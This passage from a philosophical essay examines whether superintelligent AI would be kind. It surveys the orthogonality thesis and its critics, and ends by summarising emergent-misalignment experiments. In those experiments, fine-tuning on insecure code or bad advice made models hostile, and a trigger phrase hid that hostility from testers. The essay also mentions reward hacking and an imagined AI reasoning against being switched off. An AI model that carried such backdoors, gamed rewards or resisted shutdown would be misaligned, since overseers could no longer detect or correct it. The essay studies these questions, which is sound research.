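By 1998 Yudkowsky was also unsure what the moral truth would turn out to be. In the same essay, he admitted that when he called the machines ethical, he hadn't had the faintest idea what "ethical" meant. He thought the ultimate good might require breaking up humanity for its atoms. People's fate, in his view, depended on whether the machines needed atoms, whether they valued humans, and whether they would force humans to become like them. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, everyone would die.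 If they valued humans, they might turn people into superintelligences, perhaps by force. If they neither needed atoms nor valued humans, one possible result was that they would leave people alone. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all these questions, and wrote that they changed every month.

The essay also lists sixteen ways humans and superintelligences might share a world. Yudkowsky gave "moderate probability" to the possibility that the machines would find the universe inhospitable and easy to escape, and leave it untouched for humanity. He found it implausible that they would stay and, out of wisdom, leave people alone, like a hermit on a mountain who helps only those who ask. He thought machines that stayed would either care about people and remake the world accordingly, or ignore them.

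A machine that discovered moral truth might be good without preserving humanity as it is. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors".

### Knowing what pain feels like

The British philosopher David Pearce has a more definite idea of what a superintelligence would discover. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he called for the use of biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, and in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) he connected this aim with superintelligence. His argument can be put as follows:

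1. Agony is bad in itself, and anyone who feels it knows this directly.
2. A mind that fully understood the world would know what every creature's agony feels like from the inside.
3. Whoever knows agony in this way wants it to stop.
4. Such a mind would see that nothing makes its own pain matter more than anyone else's.
5. Therefore, it would want all agony to stop.

This is more persuasive than a general appeal to moral truth because pain does seem to motivate people to stop it. Someone with a hand on a hot stove needs no further argument for moving it. Pearce pointed to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. A woman who felt her brother's toothache as sharply as her own would call the dentist for him as readily as for herself. In Pearce's view, a torturer can enjoy his work only because he does not fully grasp what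 he is doing.

A superintelligence might not have this kind of knowledge. A machine could learn which nerves fire when a patient is in pain, what he will say and how much morphine he needs, yet feel nothing. Pearce doubts that ordinary digital computers can have unified conscious experiences. He replies that a machine that does not know what pain is like lacks part of the truth, and so is not what he calls a full-spectrum superintelligence. But a machine could lack that knowledge and still outperform the best humans in almost every field, including strategy and weapons design, and Pearce's argument gives no reason to expect such a machine to be benevolent.

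A machine that felt everyone's pain would be very unlikely to leave humans alone. Pearce would rewrite the genomes of humans and wild animals so that none of them could suffer, and a machine that shared his aim might do so without waiting for consent. It might also think of a quicker method, such as the painless killing that Tsiolkovsky expected of his advanced beings. Pearce has also discussed the possibility that a machine devoted to maximising pleasure would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever feels best. To rule out these outcomes, the machine would also have to believe that people's lives, or their wishes about their lives, matter apart from how people feel.

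### Cooperation

Mark Waser, an American AI researcher, tried to show that machines would be kind without relying on their finding moral truths. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), he argued that intelligent agents with many different goals tend towards ethical behaviour because cooperation serves nearly all of them. He developed the idea in further papers up to *Rational Universal Benevolence* (2011), which draws on game theory and the evolution of ethics. The argument is roughly this:

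1. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually get more of it if others help than if they resist.
2. Others help agents that treat them well, and resist or punish those that do not.
3. An agent that lives for a long time will deal with others again and again, and cannot know whose help it will need.
4. A superintelligence would understand all this.
5. Therefore, a long-lived superintelligence would be benevolent to everyone, including humans.

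Even Bostrom's sand-counter could accept this reasoning. The advantage of honesty over cheating grows the longer two partners expect to deal with each other. Suppose two machines trade repeatedly. If both are honest, each earns 3 points a round. A machine that cheats an honest partner earns 5 points once, after which the partner stops cooperating and each earns 1 point a round. If each round has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, honesty and cheating both earn 6 points on average. If the chance is 90 per cent, honesty earns 30 points on average and cheating earns 14.

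In this game, however, a victim survives and can retaliate by refusing to trade, which humans could not do if a machine got rid of them. Suppose that a machine earns 3 points a round by trading with humans, but could earn 4 by getting rid of them and using their land itself, after losing 10 points once in the conquest. With a 50 per cent chance of another round after each one, trade brings an expected 6 points in total and conquest an expected loss of 2. With a 99 per cent chance, trade brings 300 and conquest 390. Expecting more rounds made the machine honest towards an equal, but here it favours conquering the weaker side, because the machine has longer to benefit from the land.

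Waser's argument therefore assumes that humans will always be able to offer or threaten something worth more to the machine than what it could take from them. This is reasonable for machines not much more powerful than people, which need someone to run the power stations, but much less reasonable for a superintelligence that can build its own. Economists' point that a strong party can gain by trading with a weak one doesn't solve this problem, because it compares trade with no trade, rather than with taking the weaker party's resources by force. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving him the typing, but he is safe partly because the law forbids her to kill him and take his property.

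The strong might protect the weak through a pact between civilisations, a possibility that Yudkowsky listed in 1998. Each superintelligence would give a quintillionth of its capacity to the species that created it. The superintelligences would keep the pact because about one species in a quintillion can check how earlier superintelligences behaved before it creates its own. Yudkowsky gave the idea a low probability. The value of the share would also depend on how much the superintelligence controlled. A quintillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 megawatts, less than a large power station produces. If the superintelligence controlled a hundred billion such stars, the same share would be more than two hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

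In *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (2010), Waser proposed giving machines an unchanging top goal that would be best for all, including the machines, rather than leaving everything to their own calculations. Reflexes and emotions below that goal were meant to keep a machine behaving well when it was rushed or under attack. A machine with this design might keep cooperating even when cheating became advantageous. But its kindness would come from its builders' design rather than from its intelligence.

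### A cool planet for both

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that life on Earth regulates the planet's climate, published *Novacene* in 2019, around his hundredth birthday. He expected electronic life to take over from humans as the chief understander of the cosmos. The new beings would think perhaps ten thousand times faster than people, who would seem to them about as slow as plants seem to a gardener. He nevertheless expected them to keep organic life, because of the following argument:

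1. Electronic life will live on Earth and, like organic life, will need the Earth to stay cool.
2. The Sun is gradually becoming brighter.
3. Organic life helps to keep the planet cool, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air.
4. Therefore, electronic life will have a reason to keep organic life going.

This argument doesn't require people to teach the machines morality or be strong enough to bargain with them. It only requires that the machines want to go on living on the Earth. But its conclusion concerns organic life in general, and trees, soil microbes and marine algae do most of the cooling. None of them needs humans, who currently emit around forty billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The argument therefore gives the machines a reason to preserve those organisms, but not humans.

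Even the algae would be safe only until the machines found a better way to cool the planet. Engineers have already proposed sunshades in space, and a mind ten thousand times faster than theirs might build one. The machines might also want an Earth too cold for people to survive, because the minimum energy a conventional computer needs to erase one bit is proportional to its absolute temperature. Cooling a computer from 15°C to −57°C cuts that minimum by a quarter.

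Lovelock's argument also depends on the machines staying. Moravec, de Garis and Schmidhuber all gave machines reasons to go into space, where the Earth's temperature would not matter to them. If they all left, they would no longer have Lovelock's reason to look after the planet's life. Humans would have to share the planet with any that stayed. Lovelock still expected organic life to die out eventually, and he did not imagine that the machines would grieve for humans.

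### Has knowledge made people kinder?

People who hope for benevolent machines often point to history. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that human altruism began with relatives and neighbours, where evolution favoured it, and that reason then extended it. A man who defends his conduct to his tribe has to give reasons that the others can accept, so he cannot say that his own interests come first. Once he accepts that his interests count no more than his neighbour's, he will struggle to explain why his tribe's should count more than another tribe's. Singer thought that the same reasoning leads to concern for animals.

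The psychologist Steven Pinker assembled much of the evidence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Homicide rates in western Europe fell by a factor of ten to fifty from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century, and governments abolished slavery and judicial torture. Pinker thought that the spread of books had helped, because reading lets people see the world from a stranger's point of view. He also thought that the rise in abstract reasoning measured by IQ tests had probably improved moral reasoning. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), by Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale, provides some evidence for this in individuals. Among about seven thousand Britons, those with higher intelligence scores at age ten tended to be less racist and more supportive of working women at thirty.

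These trends do not show that knowledge was the cause. Wealth may have given people more schooling and less reason to fight, and Pinker himself gave much of the credit to strong states and trade, which make violence less profitable. In Haiti, enslaved people won their freedom by rebelling, not because their owners became better informed. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), argued that people extend their sympathies when they feel safe from disease, scarcity and hostile outsiders, and withdraw them when they do not. If so, knowledge would help mainly by making life safer, and a frightened population could become less kind even if it knew as much as before.

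Knowledge has also grown without a matching growth in kindness. More than half of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Scientists know far more about what chickens can feel than they did a century ago, yet people now kill more than eighty billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Someone who thinks this killing does not matter morally will not count it as evidence against moral progress, but any society that judges the past by its own values will tend to find that history has moved towards those values.

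Knowledge, wealth and order have usually grown together, so it is hard to tell apart their effects on moral concern. The evidence would support Singer's explanation better if moral concern had widened wherever knowledge grew, including in countries that stayed poor, insecure and badly governed. At most, we can confidently conclude from history that reasoning can widen moral concern among people who are safe enough to act on it.

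Even that conclusion is about humans. In Singer's account, reason extends the concern that evolution gave people for their children and neighbours. A mother who loves her son can come to see that another woman's son is not so different. A machine that cares about nobody has no such concern to extend, and can be just as consistent about grains of sand.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of essays about how he came to believe in moral discovery and why he stopped. He warned that his memory was unreliable and that he could not bear to reread his old writings. The surviving ones largely match his account, although they show that he held a version of the argument by December 1996, a little earlier than the date he gave.

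Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, described his earlier attempt to prove that building a superintelligence was right even if nobody knew whether life had meaning. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility cannot affect any decision, however likely it is. Suppose there is only a 1 per cent chance that life has meaning, and that if it does, building the machine is worth 10 and not building it is worth 4. The expected values are then 0.1 and 0.04, so people should build it.

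The arithmetic is correct, but the argument wrongly assumes that no outcome matters if there is no meaning. By "meaning", the young Yudkowsky meant a reason that would compel any mind that understood it, and he assumed without noticing that people mean the same thing by "right". If no such reason exists, a machine could kill everyone without making a logical error, but its victims would still have wanted to live. His calculation gave that outcome the same value as one in which everyone survived. Yudkowsky wrote that he was skilled at refuting other people's arguments and would have found the gap if he had examined his own in the same way.

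Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his first, small doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want him to regret helping. He still believed that machines could discover morality, but he began to consider what morality to build into one in case it found none. This forced him to think about morality in terms that a programmer could use. The following year, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the features that designers would have to give a machine to make it benevolent.

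In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he thought the decisive change came while he was writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that was not a mind but still forced events towards a particular outcome. This gave him a third thing to compare with human intelligence and natural selection. All three steer the future into a small part of what is possible, and the outcome need not be good. He now pictured an AI as a model that connects actions with outcomes, plus a utility function. Changing the utility function would change the outcome the AI steered towards, even if the model stayed the same.

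Yudkowsky still believed that some things are right and others wrong. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), he compared two calculators on which someone types 2 + 3. One computes the sum, and can get it wrong. The other computes what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. He thought that people asking what is right are like the first calculator, because they are looking for an answer that does not depend on what they happen to choose. He worried that a machine might choose something very different from it. His later position therefore rejects internalism, at least as a claim about every possible mind, but still allows people to be mistaken about right and wrong.

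Yudkowsky also used fiction to make the point. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" in *Deep atheism and AI risk*. In the story, humans meet intelligent aliens who eat their own children, although the children are conscious and suffer. The aliens have thought about the practice, approve of it, and kept it when they became able to change. A believer in moral discovery has to say what fact the aliens have missed and why learning it would make them stop, though the story does not prove that such minds are possible.

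Yudkowsky also concluded from the new picture that his own 1997 design, insofar as it made sense at all, would have wiped out humanity for no purpose and turned everything within its reach into "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". This seems to follow from the interim goal he had announced in 1996. A machine devoted to finding the meaning of life so that it could then pursue it would have a reason to collect whatever might help the search, and no reason to stop if there was nothing to find.

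Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to build an AI, and said so in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). In the comments, the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that making an AI reliably friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a team that insisted on friendliness was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky replied that he had already worked out a few of the basic problems, and that researchers who wanted to go ahead without understanding even those looked to him "like automatic killers".

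## Does intelligence fix what a mind wants? The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. It generalises Yudkowsky's later picture of an AI, in which the machine's model of the world does not determine its utility function. If the thesis is right, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence that it will be kind or that it will want to understand the universe.

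"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom imagined a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple machine may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be unintelligent may not remain intelligent for long.

### Hume and the pebble sorters

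The idea is much older than computers. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals go from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. He also held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A woman who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. A person could have this monstrous preference without being mistaken about any fact.

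In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) restated Hume's point in terms of programs. A utility function contains information that a model of the world does not. Suppose a mind prefers a universe full of happy civilisations to one full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal in this literature. Some step in its program ranks the civilisations above the paperclips. One can imagine a program that is identical except that it ranks them the other way round.

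Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar point in a fable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). An imaginary species cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, such as 23 or 29, but the sorters have never noticed this and can't explain what makes a heap correct. A leader named Biko once declared a heap of 91 (7 × 13) correct, and it took centuries for educated sorters to feel sure that he was wrong. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 (19 × 103), and the war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

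Most of the sorters see no danger in building an AI. Better-educated societies have agreed about larger and larger heaps, while the sorters' nearest animal relatives manage only two or three pebbles and sometimes make a stupid heap of nine. The sorters therefore expect a superintelligence to see immediately that a heap of 8 is wrong. They even believe that if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it would have corrected its own utility function once it became clever enough.

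A human who works out the sorters' rule does not start building prime heaps, and an AI that worked out what humans call right might likewise not act on it. One reader objected in a comment that a superintelligence would easily see that the sorters were talking about primes, so a machine programmed to make "correct" heaps would make the right ones. That is true, but somebody must first give the machine that goal, and Biko gave his machine a different one.

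The fable is persuasive partly because no reader thinks a heap of 8 pebbles matters. Someone who believes that agony is bad in itself can agree with everything Yudkowsky wrote about pebbles and still deny that morality is anything like sorting them.

### One planner, two utility functions

Suppose a machine is deciding whether and where to build a neutrino detector, which physicists use to study the Sun and exploding stars. It could fill a lake with instruments and seal it off, but a town of 1,000 people gets its drinking water there. It could also put a smaller detector in a disused mine, or build nothing. It predicts that the lake detector would have a 90 per cent chance of working and the mine detector a 60 per cent chance.

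One utility function gives 100 for a working detector and nothing for anything else. Another gives the same 100 but subtracts 200 if the town loses its water.

| Plan | Chance of a working detector | Does the town keep its water? | Expected utility if only knowledge counts | Expected utility if the town counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 90% | No | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.9 × 100 − 200 = −110 |
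| Mine | 60% | Yes | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |
| Nothing | 0% | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The machine chooses the lake if only knowledge counts, and the mine if the town counts too. In both cases it makes the same predictions and uses the same method of multiplying, adding and picking the highest total. It would therefore get the same score on a test of skill that compared its predictions with what later happened.

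The machine that counts only knowledge may know exactly how thirsty the townspeople would be. If it learned that they would suffer twice as much as it had thought, its figure for the lake would still be 90.

Greater intelligence could save the town or harm it. The outcome depends on engineering details, because the machine's utility function doesn't include the town. Suppose the machine learns how to build a detector in the mine with a 95 per cent chance of working. Even if it values only knowledge, it will now choose the mine, and the town will keep its water. If it then learns how to raise the lake detector's chance to 99 per cent, it will go back to the lake.

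This example makes the thesis look easy to defend because the utility function is a separate component that a programmer can replace. Human brains and the neural networks of current AI have no obvious component of this kind. Such minds might develop their goals and their intelligence together, so the thesis needs further support.

### Bostrom's defence

Bostrom's basic reason for the thesis is that a search for the best means can serve any end. A critic could reply that a very intelligent mind would acquire moral beliefs, and that these would change what it wanted. Hume's theory of motivation would rule out such a change, but Bostrom did not want to depend on it. He gave three ways for the thesis to be true even if Hume was wrong. A mind might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be so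 alien that nothing in it corresponded to a human belief or desire, and still steer the world very effectively.

Bostrom thought the thesis could be compatible with moral realism for a similar reason. Even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully comprehends them must act on them, a machine might lack some faculty that full comprehension requires and still plan superbly. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any future pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could be excellent at predicting and planning either way.

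This defence relies on a narrow meaning of "intelligence", which Bostrom had good reason to choose. A machine that falls short of a philosopher's standard of full rationality may still be powerful enough to kill everyone, and predicting whether it will requires knowing about its skill and its goals. But Bostrom showed only that the thesis is consistent with moral realism. He did not prove that a mind can plan superbly without moral motives, which would be impossible if moral understanding required exactly the same abilities as good planning and always motivated whoever had it.

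### Armstrong's ways to build such a mind

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to support the thesis by describing how such machines could come to exist. He set moral realism aside, since no experiment can settle it at present, and asked which goals people could put into a machine. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what it wanted.

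Armstrong began with AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The definition works for any reward. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagined asking a hypothetical being with AIXI's unlimited resources to design the best real-world machine for some goal G. If the being can do this, a highly intelligent machine with goal G can exist.

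Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that, for some goals, every possible designer would fail to build a superintelligence that pursues them, even a whole society with a million years to work on the problem. That is hard to believe for a goal such as making paperclips. But a critic who thinks high intelligence always brings good values will expect all the designers to fail for that one reason. Armstrong acknowledged that listing these failures only illustrates how strong a claim the critic is making.

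For machines of human intelligence, he relied partly on the variety of human goals, from those of religious saints to those of serial killers. If people can build such machines at all, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had. He then extended the argument beyond those goals. A man with a gun to his head will fill in forms or walk dogs with great care, and the gun does not make him less clever. A programmer could build a similar threat into a machine. One part would do the thinking and want above all to survive, while a much simpler part would measure progress towards goal G and punish the thinking part if it fell behind. This design looks less stable for a superintelligence, because a thinking part that became far more intelligent than the part punishing it would try to disable that part.

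Armstrong's argument that the thesis holds for superintelligence uses an oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose engineers connect an oracle to a machine that has human-level intelligence and a goal G. The machine asks what many possible actions would lead to, then takes the one that best serves G. Together they pursue G with superhuman foresight, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that people could build oracles. A critic who answers that a wise oracle would refuse to help a machine with a cruel goal has to explain why nobody could ever build something that only predicts, when every superintelligence needs to predict the results of its own actions.

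The claim that a superintelligence would pursue cosmic understanding and leave humans alone requires what Armstrong called convergence, meaning that all the superintelligences people could design would end up with one of a few goals. He thought this very unlikely, because it would have to happen even when designers expected it and did everything they could to prevent it. He also asked why people who expect designers to miss their intended goals also expect them all to miss in the same direction. He found it more plausible that designers might be unable to give a superintelligence some particular kinds of goal.

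Armstrong claimed only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that humans could build, not to have proved it. He thought it was useful to designers mainly as a warning that they could not rely on a machine's intelligence to give it good goals.

### Possible, easy and likely

People often mean different things by the orthogonality thesis. Some mean that a superintelligence with a cruel or pointless final goal could exist, others that engineers could build it as easily as a kind one, and others that current training methods will produce it. Bostrom and Armstrong argued directly only for the first claim.

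Bostrom warned in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular arbitrary or kind goal. But he claimed in the same paper that simple goals, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than human-like values. That claim is about engineering and is separate from the thesis. It seemed more obvious in 2012, when many researchers pictured programmers writing a machine's goals in code. Language models now learn a good deal about human values from human writing without anyone defining those values, and it is not obvious how to train one whose only goal is to count sand.

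The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes some of the confusion about the thesis to its name. Many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" and conclude that a clever machine is no more likely to be kind than a stupid one. The forum post *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that complete generality is too inefficient to be the normal case, so real systems will give up some of it. Both posts could be right without affecting the claim that a cruel superintelligence is possible.

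If a cruel superintelligence is possible, kindness is not guaranteed, but we cannot infer from this how likely kindness is. The chance that the first superintelligence will be cruel could still be one in a million or 99 per cent. Similarly, anyone can prove that a shuffled pack of 52 cards can come out in perfect order without knowing how often to expect it, which is about once in 8 × 10^67 shuffles.

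The orthogonality thesis neither supports nor rules out the prediction that superintelligence would pursue cosmic understanding. A superintelligence could want above all to understand the universe, or it could study physics only to make better paperclips. Schmidhuber accepted that such a machine's goals could vary when he wrote that users could give his self-improving machine any goal. Anyone who forecasts curious machines therefore needs evidence about how people will build them.

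### Rationality and coherence

Immanuel Kant thought, against Hume, that moral requirements come from reason itself. On his view, a rational agent should act only on principles it could want everyone else to follow. The philosopher David Chalmers brought this disagreement into the debate in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). A more rational machine might be more moral if Kant was right, but it might have any values at all if Hume was.

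Even if a Kantian is right that a superintelligent paperclip maker is not fully rational, that would not stop it from making paperclips. Müller and Cannon (2021) write in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that Chalmers himself granted that a superintelligence with purely instrumental abilities is possible. The Kantian argument is reassuring only if a machine must be rational in Kant's sense to be dangerous.

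Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offered a different argument from intelligence to ethics, using premises he thought Bostrom already accepted. He began by pointing out that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It is unclear whether staples count, whether clips only 20 nanometres long count, and whether clips still count if nobody can ever use them because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its goal is.

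If a machine corrects its final goal by comparing it with some other standard, that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. Petersen answered that the machine can look for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and its ideas about its goal until they fit together. People do something similar when they want to be happy but have to work out what a happy life would be.

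Petersen then argued that a coherent planner has to cooperate with its future selves. Because a program can copy and divide itself, the line between its future selves and its descendants is blurred. He thought the line between its past selves and its ancestors would be blurred too, so the machine would treat its designers as earlier stages of the same project. It would consider why they had wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted clips that hold paper. Their goals are bound up with other people's, so the machine would have to make sense of everyone's goals together. Petersen thought that such reasoning is plausibly ethical reasoning.

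The step from ancestors to ethics is the hardest to accept. People know that natural selection gave them desires that led their ancestors to have children, yet many use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood their own goals. A machine could likewise treat its designers' intentions as just a fact about its history. Petersen also allowed that coherence alone may not be enough, citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

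Petersen gave about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because he found each step of his argument plausible but all of them together much less so. For example, if an argument has six independent steps and each has an 82 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.82^6, or about 30 per cent. He also said that his argument did not apply if engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the shape. The machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal, and people "would still be in serious trouble".

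### Two senses of intelligence

The standard argument that AI could destroy humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon think that both claims are true but that each depends on a different sense of "intelligence". The claim about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. Humans can also reflect on their goals and revise them, so a being with far greater general intelligence should be able to do the same.

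Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine imagine it thinking that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent. To have these thoughts, it must be able to think about more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would then be unable to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

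Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine could have all these thoughts, but it would judge any new goal by the one it already has, like the machine that loves stamps. A machine that wants paperclips would nearly always find that it could make more of them by keeping that goal.

He described an exception in which a more powerful machine, able to read the paperclip maker's code, captures it and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the captor will smash it and then destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will create and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker gives up its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

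Häggström also argued that greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, he wrote, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so it is false that killing all humans has negative utility if the number of wins stays the same. This reply works only if such words get their meaning from the machine's own goal. A moral realist will say that killing everyone is bad regardless of anyone's goals. Häggström admitted that moral realism leaves some issues unsettled.

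Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence, by the usual definition, would be good at moral reasoning. Their objection succeeds against anyone who imagines it as good at planning but otherwise stupid. But being able to see what is right is different from caring about it, and they said little to show that the first leads to the second. They also conceded that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage, so denying that it is a general intelligence would not make it less dangerous.

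### Whether morality comes with learning

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung defended the thesis mainly by distinguishing ability from motive. A superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics and have no desire to follow their advice. He also considered the objection that humans often revise their final goals after reflection. He replied that the deepest human goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This reply is doubtful, since hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause. He also replied that intelligence and goals may be independent in AI systems but not in people.

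The most direct argument against the orthogonality thesis would combine moral realism with internalism. Dung cited a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thought that realists were more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably smaller. He argued that even people who hold both views could only deny that a machine unmoved by morality was making genuine moral judgements.

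The philosopher Peter Railton offers critics of the thesis some evidence. Dung reports that Railton pointed to the mental deficits of psychopaths as evidence that people learn to respond to the moral features of a situation together with its other features. If the same is true of machines, engineers may be unable to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. An amoral superintelligence would then be unlikely, though still possible. Dung answered that moral sensitivity is an ability, not a motive. That is a good answer if the two can develop separately in a learning machine, but Railton's evidence puts that in doubt.

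The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the thesis. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes him as writing that anyone who accepts it can't regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. Dung, in a later summary of his paper, repeated Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of the scientists who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish, and a law of April 1933 drove Jews out of university posts, so their departure is poor evidence of moral insight. Armstrong listed counterexamples, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate who supported Hitler. Education may still improve people, because they already have some concern for others, without improving every possible mind.

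Goertzel's objection is also about likelihood. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he criticised Bostrom for moving too easily from what is possible to what people should worry about. He expected a real machine's goals to develop together with its intelligence as it learned and dealt with people, and he thought a superintelligence with a goal as silly as making paperclips was very improbable. Bostrom's argument that such a machine is possible does not refute this. But even a rich and subtle goal can leave humans out, so Goertzel's argument does not show that a superintelligence would probably be kind.

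A recent forum essay, *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, accepts that Hume's argument applies to final goals but doubts that it applies to how a machine pursues them. A machine might use decent methods even if its goal was worthless. But if it had adopted those methods only because cooperation was useful, they would be no more secure than the kindness Waser expected.

### What retraining does to language models

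Dung found some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, because systems become good at earning whatever reward they are given, however pointless the behaviour. For example, a system that was supposed to race in a video game instead went round in circles collecting rewards. Dung left open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce the wide range of skills a superintelligence would have.

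Language models provide a more direct test, because researchers can change a model's values and see what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples had nothing to do with humanity or its future. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never answered this way. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6 per cent.

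In a control experiment, the examples contained the same flawed code, but the user said he needed it for a class on computer security. That model did not become hostile, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The bad intention implied by the original examples seems to have mattered. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave hostile answers when the phrase was there and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem.

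Later researchers strengthened the effect and also reversed it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their models gave hostile answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of the answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a hostile model's good behaviour.

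These experiments fit the orthogonality thesis well. A small amount of training changed what the models appeared to want but left them able to write fluent and relevant answers, so their intelligence did not keep their old values in place. However, training a model to do one bad thing made it worse in many ways, whereas a programmer can change one value in a utility function and leave the rest alone. This may be because the model had learned from human writing that people who do one such thing often do others. Railton could take some encouragement from this, since it suggests that a learning machine's values are linked to one another and to its knowledge of people.

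The experiments do not settle the main dispute about superintelligence. When a language model answers a question about ruling the world, it may be closer to playing a part than to stating a final goal. The models also had no chance to think for years about their new values and decide whether to keep them. Müller and Cannon's argument is about minds that can do this, so a hostile model that has never reflected on its hostility is not a counterexample.

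### Values in larger models

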